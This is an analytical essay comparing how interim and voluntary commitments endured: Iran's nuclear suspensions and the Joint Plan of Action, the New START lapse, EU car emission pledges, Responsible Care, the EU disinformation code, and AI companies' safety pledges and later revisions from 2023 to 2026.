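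The documents mostly support the Europeans on this point, because the IAEA recorded an explicit undertaking about feed material in November 2003. Iran claims that IAEA staff had originally placed conversion outside any definition of "enrichment-related". Even if they had, Iran's November message mentioned feed material separately. But the Tehran statement had left the definition to the IAEA, so if its staff first gave a narrower one, Iran may have believed that conversion was allowed.

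On 18 June the board called on Iran to stop producing UF6 and all centrifuge parts. It also asked Iran to reconsider building a heavy-water research reactor, a type well suited to producing plutonium for weapons. Iran had promised nothing about the reactor. The board described the reactor request as a further voluntary measure, but included it in the same resolution as its complaints about the suspension.

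Iran withdrew the commitments it had added in February but kept those it had made in the autumn. Its chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, first told reporters that Iran would reconsider its suspension of enrichment. Dawn's *Iran backs off from threat* reported that the state news agency then carried a correction, in which he said that Iran did not want to enrich for the time being and would reconsider only the other activities. On 23 June Iran told the IAEA that it would resume making centrifuge parts and assembling and testing centrifuges from 29 June, under IAEA supervision.

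The IAEA kept visiting and found that by 10 October Iran had assembled 135 new rotors, the spinning parts of centrifuges. This raised the total at Natanz by about 12 per cent in a little over three months, to 1,274. The centrifuges already installed stayed idle, and inspectors found their seals and cameras undisturbed. But Iran refused to let the IAEA seal the new rotors, and the agency said it could not monitor their assembly effectively without seals. In August Iran also began a much larger conversion campaign with 37 tonnes of yellowcake. By mid-October it had produced about two tonnes of uranium tetrafluoride but apparently no more UF6.

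Iran's justification was that the E3 had broken their promise first. Business Recorder's *Iran could resume centrifuge assembly, ministry says* reported Iranian anger that the Europeans had not helped normalise relations with the IAEA as they had pledged. The June board meeting brought Iran criticism instead of the recognition it expected, but the E3 had promised only to work for recognition, since they could not control the other board members' votes. Iran had also tested the UF6 line before the board met, so if the suspension covered conversion, Iran broke the bargain before the Europeans did. To claim that it was released from the February terms, Iran therefore had to show that conversion had always been outside the suspension.

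### Paris, November 2004

After the June letter, the E3 still offered to continue negotiating if Iran returned to the full suspension. In September they helped secure a board resolution that prepared the way for a report to the Security Council in November, and in October they outlined what Iran might gain from a long-term agreement.

The two sides agreed on new terms in Paris, which appear in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Paris Agreement* (2004). Iran would again stop making, importing, assembling and testing centrifuges. For the first time, it also expressly suspended "all tests or production at any uranium conversion installation". Under the agreement, the suspension was voluntary and "not a legal obligation" but essential to continuing the process, and Iran would sustain it while the two sides negotiated long-term arrangements. Just before the suspension was due to begin, Iran asked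 to keep 20 centrifuges running, then dropped the demand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Drops Key Demand, Agrees to Suspend Nuclear Enrichment*.

In return the Europeans promised to restart trade talks, to support Iran's bid to join the World Trade Organization and to back the director general in reporting on Iran "as he considers appropriate". This last promise resembles what the E3 had offered in February. Iran complained that it had already suspended work on centrifuge parts in exchange for that promise and then had to suspend conversion to get it again. The complaint has some force, but it leaves out that Iran withdrew from the February terms between the two deals.

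Slow negotiations suited the Europeans because the suspension was to last as long as the talks. The E3 already had much of what they wanted, while Iran bore the burden of stopping work. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office says the nuclear working group was deadlocked by March 2005 because Iran wanted to end the suspension quickly and the Europeans wanted to keep it. *The Chronology of Main Events in the EU3/EU and Iran's Negotiations*, a Foreign Affairs Committee document by the researcher Elahe Mohtasham, says Britain hoped to keep the talks going until Iran's presidential election in June, in case a more pragmatic president made a deal possible.

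The two sides also had incompatible ideas about the final agreement. The Paris text called for "objective guarantees" that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful, without saying whether Iran could enrich uranium. In March Iran proposed to enrich on a limited scale, turn all the enriched uranium into fuel rods immediately and allow inspectors at its plants at all times. The Europeans objected that Iran had given no comprehensible civilian reason for producing enriched uranium.

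In May Iran signalled that it would restart conversion. The E3 warned that this would end the talks, and Rouhani met their foreign ministers in Geneva. Iran then agreed to extend the suspension by about two months, and the Europeans agreed to present a full proposal by the end of July or early August. This extension was the last change to the interim terms that both sides accepted.

On 1 August Iran announced that it would resume conversion. The IAEA asked it to wait until inspectors had installed more cameras, which gave the E3 time to deliver their offer on 5 August. Iran rejected the offer on 8 August, began work at Esfahan the same day and removed the IAEA's seals two days later. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, the IAEA had to agree to their removal because the suspension was voluntary.

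In a summary circulated by the IAEA (2005), the Europeans offered Iran economic cooperation, help with civilian nuclear power and assured supplies of reactor fuel. In exchange, Iran would make a binding commitment to give up all fuel-cycle activities except building and running light-water power and research reactors. It would also promise never to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and would stop building its heavy-water reactor. Ministers would review the agreement every ten years, but Iran would need the Europeans' explicit consent to change it.

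Iran argued that this violated the Paris Agreement, because it had entered the talks on the understanding that it would keep a limited enrichment programme under guarantees. It accused the Europeans of dragging out the talks until a temporary suspension became permanent. The Europeans pointed out that Iran had promised to maintain the suspension during negotiations and had ended it unilaterally.

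The Europeans were proposing terms for a final agreement, not unilaterally tightening the interim commitment, and they told Iran they were open to other ideas. Iran could refuse the offer and keep the suspension going while both sides tried again. It also announced the restart four days before it received the offer, although it said it already knew roughly what the offer contained. Iran was therefore the first to depart from the interim commitment. It is harder to judge whether the Europeans were negotiating in good faith, because they had never promised that Iran could enrich uranium but had given it little sign that the suspension would end.

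The E3 ended the talks, as they had said they would. The board expressed "serious concern" in a resolution that the IAEA (2005) released on 11 August. The board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September and reported it to the Security Council the following February. Iran restarted enrichment tests that month. It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had never ratified, so the IAEA lost some of its access when the suspension ended.

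### Which promises lasted

| What Iran suspended | When it agreed | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment at Natanz | November 2003 | February 2006, after 27 months |
| Making parts, assembling and testing centrifuges | February 2004 | June 2004, after four months |
| The same work, second suspension | November 2004 | Iran kept this in place when it restarted conversion, and announced in January 2006 that it would resume suspended research |
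| All conversion | November 2004 | August 2005, after about eight and a half months |

Iran twice withdrew only part of the suspension, and both times it withdrew the part it had added most recently. The older restraint remained in force while the two sides argued about the newer ones. An added term can therefore fail without ending the original commitment, at least for a time. Iran helped to keep the commitments separate by specifying in its letters how far each withdrawal went. In June 2004 it announced that it was ending only the "expanded voluntary measures", and in August 2005 it said that it would still suspend everything except conversion.

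The order in which Iran added the promises may not explain its choices, though. Conversion and parts manufacture were also the least provocative activities to restart. Enrichment at Natanz would have caused a far more serious crisis, because it brings a country much closer to material for a bomb. Iran defended the restart at Esfahan by arguing that conversion posed almost no risk of proliferation. If it was looking for the least provocative way to pressure the Europeans, it would have made the same choices whatever the order of the promises.

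Iran's domestic politics also changed during the talks. RFE/RL reported that conservative legislators and newspapers in Iran attacked the Paris deal as soon as it was made. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won the presidency in June 2005. His election might explain why Iran rejected the offer so sharply, but it cannot explain the whole change of course, because Iran had begun to threaten a restart in early May and Rouhani was still the chief negotiator in July.

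The sequence also cannot show that harder European demands caused Iran to comply less, because the demands grew partly out of existing doubts about its compliance. Iran had hidden much of its programme for two decades, and when the E3 pressed for a wider suspension in early 2004, they had just received a definition of the suspension that left out centrifuge parts. In November 2004 the IAEA reported that it had accounted for all of Iran's declared nuclear material but could not yet rule out undeclared material. A government in the E3's position would probably have asked for more whether or not Iran resented it.

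The restart had mixed results for Iran. In June 2006 the six powers then dealing with Iran (the E3, the United States, Russia and China) made an offer that accepted the Esfahan plant, as Mohtasham's chronology for the Foreign Affairs Committee notes. Ten months after Iran had broken the Paris terms by operating the plant, the other side no longer insisted on closing it. In July, however, the Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. By March 2007 Iran could show inspectors 269 tonnes of UF6, and by May it was feeding gas into eight groups of 164 centrifuges, or 1,312 machines.

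The parties found it harder to agree on a second suspension than on the first. The six powers required Iran to suspend all enrichment, including research, before negotiations began. Iran offered to discuss suspension during the talks but would not agree to it in advance. In April 2007 negotiators were again trying to define a freeze, and some discussed letting Iran run its centrifuges without gas, but the six powers rejected any such exception. Both positions make sense given the experience of 2003 to 2005. The Europeans had seen Iran use every gap in the definition of suspension, and the Iranians had been promised rewards that did not arrive, even as the temporary measure expanded.

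### The Joint Plan of Action, 2013 to 2015

On 24 November 2013 Iran and the same six powers agreed on another interim commitment, the Joint Plan of Action. The text published by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, describes Iran's obligations as "voluntary measures", much as the Paris text had. This time, however, the parties set a six-month period, renewable by mutual consent. They created a Joint Commission to deal with problems and made the IAEA responsible for verifying the nuclear measures.

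The Joint Plan of Action took effect on 20 January 2014 and was planned to last six months. The parties agreed to extend it in July until 24 November, and then again until 30 June 2015, so it lasted more than seventeen months. On 30 June 2015 they asked the IAEA to continue its work under the plan, according to the IAEA's *Status of Iran's nuclear programme in relation to the Joint Plan* (2016). The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), followed in 2015.

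Iran's compliance was good but not perfect. In April 2014 it was reducing its stock of more highly enriched uranium as promised, but it was late in starting up a conversion plant that it needed to meet its obligations by July, according to a monthly IAEA update seen by Reuters (*Iran is complying with nuclear deal with powers*, 2014). According to another update, described by Ynetnews, Iran had temporarily halted work that made its higher-grade uranium less suitable for bombs. But it was still meeting its commitments, was not enriching above 5 per cent and had made no further advances at its two enrichment plants or its unfinished heavy-water reactor.

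At the end of June 2015 Iran held 7,537 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas, just under a ceiling of about 7,650 kilograms, according to Reuters' *IAEA Says Iran Complies With Interim Deal But Questions Remain* (2015). An American research organisation raised questions about the IAEA's report. The parties could check the stockpile against a numerical limit, whereas in 2004 Iran and the IAEA had disagreed about whether the suspension covered UF6 production at all.

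The parties also kept other disputes separate from the Joint Plan. In February 2015 the IAEA reported that Iran had not explained two matters the agency had raised under a different arrangement (Iran Watch, 2015), but the Joint Plan continued. In June 2004, by contrast, the IAEA board had combined its complaints about the suspension with a new request about the heavy-water reactor in one resolution, and Iran had responded by withdrawing part of the suspension.

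Clear limits and regular renewal probably helped the interim agreement last. Because the period was fixed, Iran did not have to fear that silence or delay would make a temporary restraint permanent, and the six powers had to ask for more time if they wanted it. Precise ceilings also gave inspectors something to measure, so either side could find out quickly if the other was cheating.

But the bargain itself was much easier for Iran to accept. Under the Joint Plan it could continue to enrich up to 5 per cent, close to what it had proposed in March 2005 and the Europeans had refused. The United States was now a party, too. During the Paris talks it had stayed outside and offered only modest help, such as dropping its opposition to Iran starting talks on joining the World Trade Organization. The two interim agreements differed in scope, participants and procedure, and two cases are too few to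 show how much each difference contributed. If the six powers had demanded a complete halt to enrichment in mid-2014, the Joint Commission might not have saved the plan.

### The New START limits after February 2026

Russia and the United States faced the opposite problem when New START, a final agreement, expired on 5 February 2026 and they had to decide whether to replace it with an interim commitment. They had signed the treaty in 2010 and extended it in 2021. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles, and provided for inspections and exchanges of information.

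Russian President Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States continue to observe the numerical limits. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which draws on the Russian broadcaster RT, says the offer was for one year and depended on the United States doing the same. The United States did not take it up. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, American officials did not want to limit their arsenal while China was expanding its own, and would consider a new agreement only if China took part.

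The treaty ended on its own terms, so neither country broke a promise by letting the limits lapse. Russia's offer depended on an American response, so it did not create a commitment by itself. Russian officials have nevertheless blamed Washington. In July, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva attributed the lapse to an American wish to be free to use its nuclear capability, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire* (2026) from Sputnik, a state-owned outlet. In November, Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization issued a declaration regretting that the proposal "was not implemented" (Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026)).

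The two countries may have had a looser understanding at first. Two days after the treaty expired, the arms-control podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a future agreement. Kommersant, however, reports that the two countries had no tacit understandings and no negotiations. If the handshake deal existed, its six months ran out in early August, when a source told the newspaper that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no sense in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

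The title of that article, which means "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", describes the bargaining problem that Fearon identified. The United States passed up an agreement that was available immediately and held out for one it preferred. Holding out may prove sensible if China eventually joins, but for now neither Russia nor the United States has any formal limit on its strategic arsenal. These statements are also little evidence of conduct, because a government can complain about the lapse while adding warheads, or refuse to renew the limits while staying below them.

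In October President Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, at a possible meeting in November. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for urgent negotiations but said that Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals. Moscow and Washington could have kept the old limits for a year by agreeing between themselves, but negotiators of the larger agreement would also have to decide how to treat the weapons of China, Britain and France. France announced in March that it would no longer disclose how many it has.

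## Industry pledges that governments later tightened

A government that dislikes how another State keeps an interim agreement can complain, bargain or leave. If it dislikes how an industry keeps a pledge, it can also pass a law. A voluntary programme can therefore end because companies stop doing what they promised, or because a law starts requiring the same conduct, as later happened with some AI developers' safety pledges. The two endings look alike from outside, but only the first is a failure of durability, because in the second the promised conduct has become part of the final framework.

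Which of the two happened depends on whether companies were keeping their promise when the law was enacted, and on whether the law requires at least as much as they promised. The date of the law is not enough to tell.

### The car makers' 140 grams

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008. That was about a quarter less than the 1995 average, which was 185 grams according to Just Auto's *Belgium*. Japanese and Korean makers promised in 1999 to reach the same target by 2009 (Council of the European Union, 2008).

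Under the European Commission's plan, ACEA's board would adopt a non-contractual commitment and the Commission would respond with a formal recommendation. The Commission also undertook to consider binding legislation, which it could propose if the carmakers fell short.

The European Environment Agency later published yearly averages for all new cars sold in the EU, including Asian makes. The last column shows a steady fall from 185 to 140 grams.

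| Year | Average (g/km) | Steady path to 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 172 | 168 |
| 2001 | 170 | 164 |
| 2002 | 167 | 161 |
| 2003 | 166 | 157 |
| 2004 | 163 | 154 |
| 2005 | 162 | 150 |
| 2006 | 161 | 147 |
| 2007 | 159 | 143 |
| 2008 | 154 | 140 |
| 2009 | 146 | |
| 2010 | 140 | |

Official reports at the time put the averages slightly lower, partly because they adjusted for a change in the test procedure. In June 2005 the Commission announced that carmakers had cut emissions by 11.8 per cent between 1995 and 2003, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005). That met ACEA's intermediate target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. But the target was well above the level that equal yearly cuts would have reached by then, so carmakers could meet it and still be behind schedule. They had cut about 2.7 grams a year and now needed to cut about 4.6 grams a year to meet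 the final target.

Later that year an unnamed Commission source told reporters that the makers would miss the target and predicted a 2008 average of 145 to 148 grams. The actual average was 153.5 grams, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010), and the old adjustment would have lowered it by only about one gram. The industry had made roughly 70 per cent of the promised cut.

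In April 2009 the EU adopted Regulation 443/2009, which required an average of 130 grams by 2015. The European Commission (2009) then stopped monitoring the pledges because the regulation had superseded them. By then the European makers had already missed the deadline in ACEA's pledge. The Japanese and Korean makers still had months to go, so nobody could yet tell whether they would keep theirs.

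### Did the threat of law help?

Between 2000 and 2006 the average fell by less than 2 grams a year. In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would legislate, and over the next four years the average fell by about 5 grams a year. This suggests that a specific, imminent law influenced the makers more than the distant possibility of one.

Other things changed at the same time. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a campaign group's report, attributes the fuel-saving models of 2008 to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes based on CO2. The recession and government payments for scrapping old cars then encouraged people to buy smaller ones. Earlier progress came partly from buyers switching to diesel. DieselNet's *EU* calls the pledges an important factor in that shift, but low fuel taxes in several countries also made diesel attractive.

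The threat had little force before 2007, for reasons the repeated-game models would predict. Breaches took a long time to detect. According to Transport & Environment's *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, the official figures for 2004 were still unpublished in 2006 and were due some 20 months after 2004 ended. The promise was also collective, so a company that sold heavy, powerful cars could leave the cuts to its competitors. Finally, the punishment was mild. Carmakers paid nothing for missing the 2008 target, and although the law set a limit 10 grams below what they had promised, it gave them seven more years to reach it.

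Carmakers might have had a reason not to do too well. The EU's ultimate objective was 120 grams by 2012, and reaching 140 easily would have made that objective look achievable. This incentive is called the ratchet effect. The averages alone cannot show whether any company held back on purpose, and the carmakers themselves blamed buyers' taste for larger cars and safety rules that added weight.

The pledge gave the industry time, whether or not that was its purpose. The EU might not have been able to pass a law in 1998, because countries with large car industries would probably have resisted. If they had blocked it, the alternative to a weak pledge would have been no restraint.

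The 2009 regulation set a separate target for each manufacturer and fined those that missed it for every car they sold. A maker 5 grams over its limit owed €235 per car. The EU average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early, and reached about 120 in 2015. Some of this improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that cars emitted about 9 per cent more on the road than in official tests in 2001, and 42 per cent more in 2015. Test results fell by about 30 per cent over the period, but on those estimates emissions on the road fell by only about 8 per cent. The fines made manufacturers meet the measured target, but also gave them more reason to seek good test results.

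### Responsible Care

American chemical companies created Responsible Care in 1989 to try to repair their reputation, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

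The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for poor performance.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked, using official emissions reports from 3,606 chemical plants. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry. The data ran from 1987 to 1996, so it covered members before and after the programme began.

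Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members did not lead the improvement. After 1990 the average non-member improved about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, and the average member only about 2 points faster. A company could have seen its own emissions fall and credited the programme, even though the programme had made no difference.

### The problem of who joins

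King and Lenox found that large, well-known firms were more likely to join the programme, as were firms that polluted more than others of their kind. If members then improve slowly, the programme may have let them relax, or they may have had older plants that were harder to clean up. The programme could also be wrongly credited with reductions that companies had already planned, since those companies may join to get credit for them.

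King and Lenox first compared members with non-members, adjusting for size, fame, branch of industry and starting emissions. Members improved more slowly, but the adjustment could not remove differences that the data did not record. They then compared each company with itself over time, which removes any difference that stays constant. In this comparison, the gap for the years after 1990 was no longer statistically significant. However, the comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, since membership grew only from 130 to 160 firms. The results are therefore better evidence that the programme brought no large improvement than that it did harm.

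In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the circumstances of a company's other plants, which could make the company more likely to join the programme without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were examining. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less because it has already done part of the work, but that pressure should not by itself change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If plants whose owners joined for such reasons become cleaner, the programme probably caused the improvement.

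An early version of their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership did not reduce pollution per employee, and in some calculations members' plants emitted 7 to 9 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants. Their final estimate, from a larger sample, was that membership raised total pollution by about 16 per cent. The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread between a company's plants, so the comparison would be unreliable if, for example, Dow's engineers took what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana.

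The promise covered accidents as well as pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method and found that membership made accidents less likely. An accident can stop production and kill employees, so a company already has reasons to prevent one, and shared advice may be enough to help. Cutting emissions, by contrast, often costs the company money and mostly benefits its neighbours.

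The programme also helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began. Outsiders apparently gave the industry more credit even though members were no better than non-members at cutting pollution in those years.

### Compulsory certification

Phillips (2006) estimated that legislation covered 13 per cent of the original Responsible Care activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, responded by replacing the programme's codes with a management system and requiring outside certification from 2005. Research may have contributed to the change. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with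 a direct role in improving the programme.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna tested the new requirement in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. This controls for constant differences between the groups and for events that affected both equally, such as a recession. It does not control for members' emissions already following a different trend, so they also modelled which companies chose to be members. They found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic used the same approach with 1,136 plants in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) and found no significant effect on the probability or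 severity of accidents.

These results do not rule out a small benefit, and they give no sign that compulsory audits made willing companies do less, as imposed minimums did in some laboratory games. The most likely reason for the weak effect is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. A company could pass with modest goals, whereas the car regulation specified the result that manufacturers had to achieve.

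Responsible Care has lasted a long time, partly because it set few requirements that a member could fail to meet. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) states that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits, and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. These are the association's own figures and include no comparison with other companies.

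### The disinformation code

Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first signatories of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. Their commitments included disclosing who paid for political advertisements, acting against fake accounts and helping researchers. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020. In 2020 the European Commission found that the companies applied the code inconsistently and reported too little data for outsiders to judge it. The Commission then published guidance on what a stronger code should contain.

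The signatories wrote the EU's 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation themselves, and 34 organisations signed it in June of that year. It had 44 commitments and 128 measures, but each company could choose which ones to accept for its services, so the added terms bound only companies that had agreed to them. Companies also had an incentive to sign because the EU was about to adopt the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, including risks from disinformation. Following a recognised code would help a platform show that it was doing this. Platforms that break the Act can be fined up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

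| Date | Change in terms | Who left or dropped commitments | Who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | More detailed commitments and reporting | None of the largest platforms | Meta (Facebook's owner), Google, Twitter, Microsoft, TikTok |
| May 2023 | None, but the Act's duties were three months away | Twitter left entirely | Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok |
| January to July 2025 | The code became part of the Act's system, with compulsory audits | Google dropped fact-checking, and platforms together dropped almost a third of their measures | The same four companies, with fewer commitments |

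Twitter's exit is weak evidence that the 2022 terms were too strict. Twitter had accepted them before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and cut most of its staff. In February 2023 the Commission criticised Twitter's first report under the new code for lacking data, and Twitter left three months later. The change of owner explains the exit at least as well as the change in terms, since the other large platforms stayed under the same code.

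Twitter was still subject to the law after it withdrew from its voluntary commitment. In December 2023 the Commission opened an investigation under the Act into the company, by then called X, partly to examine whether its user-written notes worked against manipulation. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches, including misleading verification badges and poor access to data for researchers.

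In February 2025 the Commission and national regulators approved the code as a code of conduct under the Act, with effect from 1 July. Auditors must now check whether very large platforms keep the commitments they signed, and the Commission can use the code as a benchmark when it judges how they handle disinformation. Signing is still voluntary, but the Act's preamble allows the Commission to consider an unexplained refusal when deciding whether a platform has broken the law.

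Companies revised their lists of commitments before the change took effect. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checking to its search results or YouTube videos and would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments. Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy organisation, found that the number of measures the large platforms had accepted had fallen by almost a third since 2022.

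Some of these withdrawals simply abandoned a commitment, since no law required the fact-checking that Google gave up. Withdrawals from promises on political advertising are harder to classify. A separate EU law on the transparency of such advertising was due to apply from October 2025, so a platform could regard its voluntary promise as redundant. Google had also announced that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before that law applied, so it would have none to label.

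There is little evidence on whether the code reduced disinformation, because the companies measured their own performance and nobody collected comparable figures before 2018. In a pilot study published in September 2023, the company TrustLab found that false content was easier to find on X than on five other platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The study had no earlier figures for X, so it cannot show whether this was because X had left the code.

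The way the EU absorbed the code gave platforms a reason to drop commitments. The car regulation bound every large manufacturer, so none could escape it by withdrawing a promise. Under the Digital Services Act, however, platforms could choose which commitments auditors would check, and compulsory audits made each commitment more expensive to keep. The approaching law therefore weakened the voluntary code just before absorbing it, and took over a shorter list of commitments than the companies had signed in 2022.

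## AI developers' public safety pledges, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made AI developers' first joint safety pledges to the US government, accepting eight commitments on testing, security and public trust. The commitments were interim as well as voluntary, because the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The Biden administration also expected laws to follow, and said in the White House fact sheet announcing the pledges, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, that it would prepare an executive order and pursue legislation.

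Eight more companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). President Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments at that time. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models.

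The July signatories' promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company that stayed behind the leaders would have had no obligations under them. When the second group signed, the White House changed the criterion to any model more powerful than the company's own best, which also covered companies far from the frontier.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

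Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the commitment on model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run the model) became three indicators, worth one point each: protecting the weights with cybersecurity measures, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it.

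Two scorers separately judged all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the judgements (363 of 480) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average company scored 53 per cent.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks or other proof of origin for AI-made audio and images | 92% |
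| Public reports on capabilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

| Signed | Company scores | Average |
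|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The paper is inconsistent about the scores for Palantir and Scale AI, which its text gives as 37 per cent each. It also gives the average for weight security as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, a difference that depends entirely on whether Palantir gets credit for its security. The tables above use the higher company scores because they match the published group averages.

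The high score for watermarking is misleading because eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models and still received most of the points. The other eight averaged 84 per cent. All 16 got a point for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through testing agreements with the institute.

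A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. A company might guard its weights well but say nothing about it, perhaps because describing the defences would help a thief. Some points were easy to earn. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores could therefore be too low for some commitments and too high for others.

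Public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments in which companies promised to publish what they did, so a failure to publish counts directly against them. This makes its results the most informative. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models, but only five published safety evaluations.

The scores reflect a single date, so they do not show whether compliance was improving or declining, or what the pledge changed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41 per cent, but the members were also the largest developers and may have had safety teams and testing programmes even without the pledge. King and Lenox faced the same problem when they studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six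 months after signing, what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it regardless.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list overlapped with the American one but also included Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, Zhipu in China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Elon Musk's xAI.

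Under these commitments, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

By the spring of 2025, about a dozen of the roughly 20 companies that had signed had published a framework, several of them only days before the Paris summit. xAI met the deadline with a draft, said it would finish the policy within three months, and published the final version in August. The companies that had not published missed a deadline they had accepted less than a year earlier, and they faced no penalty. But the published frameworks gave outsiders much more to check than the 2023 pledges had, because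 each company had written down what it would do and when.

The Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, which is its weakness. A developer that finds a threshold inconvenient can raise it and still claim to follow the text. The pledge's durability therefore depends on how companies revise their own policies.

### Loosening by Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies had written safety policies before Seoul and later changed them in the same direction.

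| Company | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind a model's dangers | February 2026: no general pledge to pause, and a promise to hold back only when Anthropic has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | December 2023: release no model that remains above "medium" risk after safeguards, and stop developing one that remains above "high" | April 2025: require safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, but perhaps lower them if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones |

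Anthropic added an exception to the pledge before abandoning it. From October 2024, its policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the American government to regulate. The 2026 version went much further by separating what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moving much of the old policy into the second category. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals.

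Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated part of this argument in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

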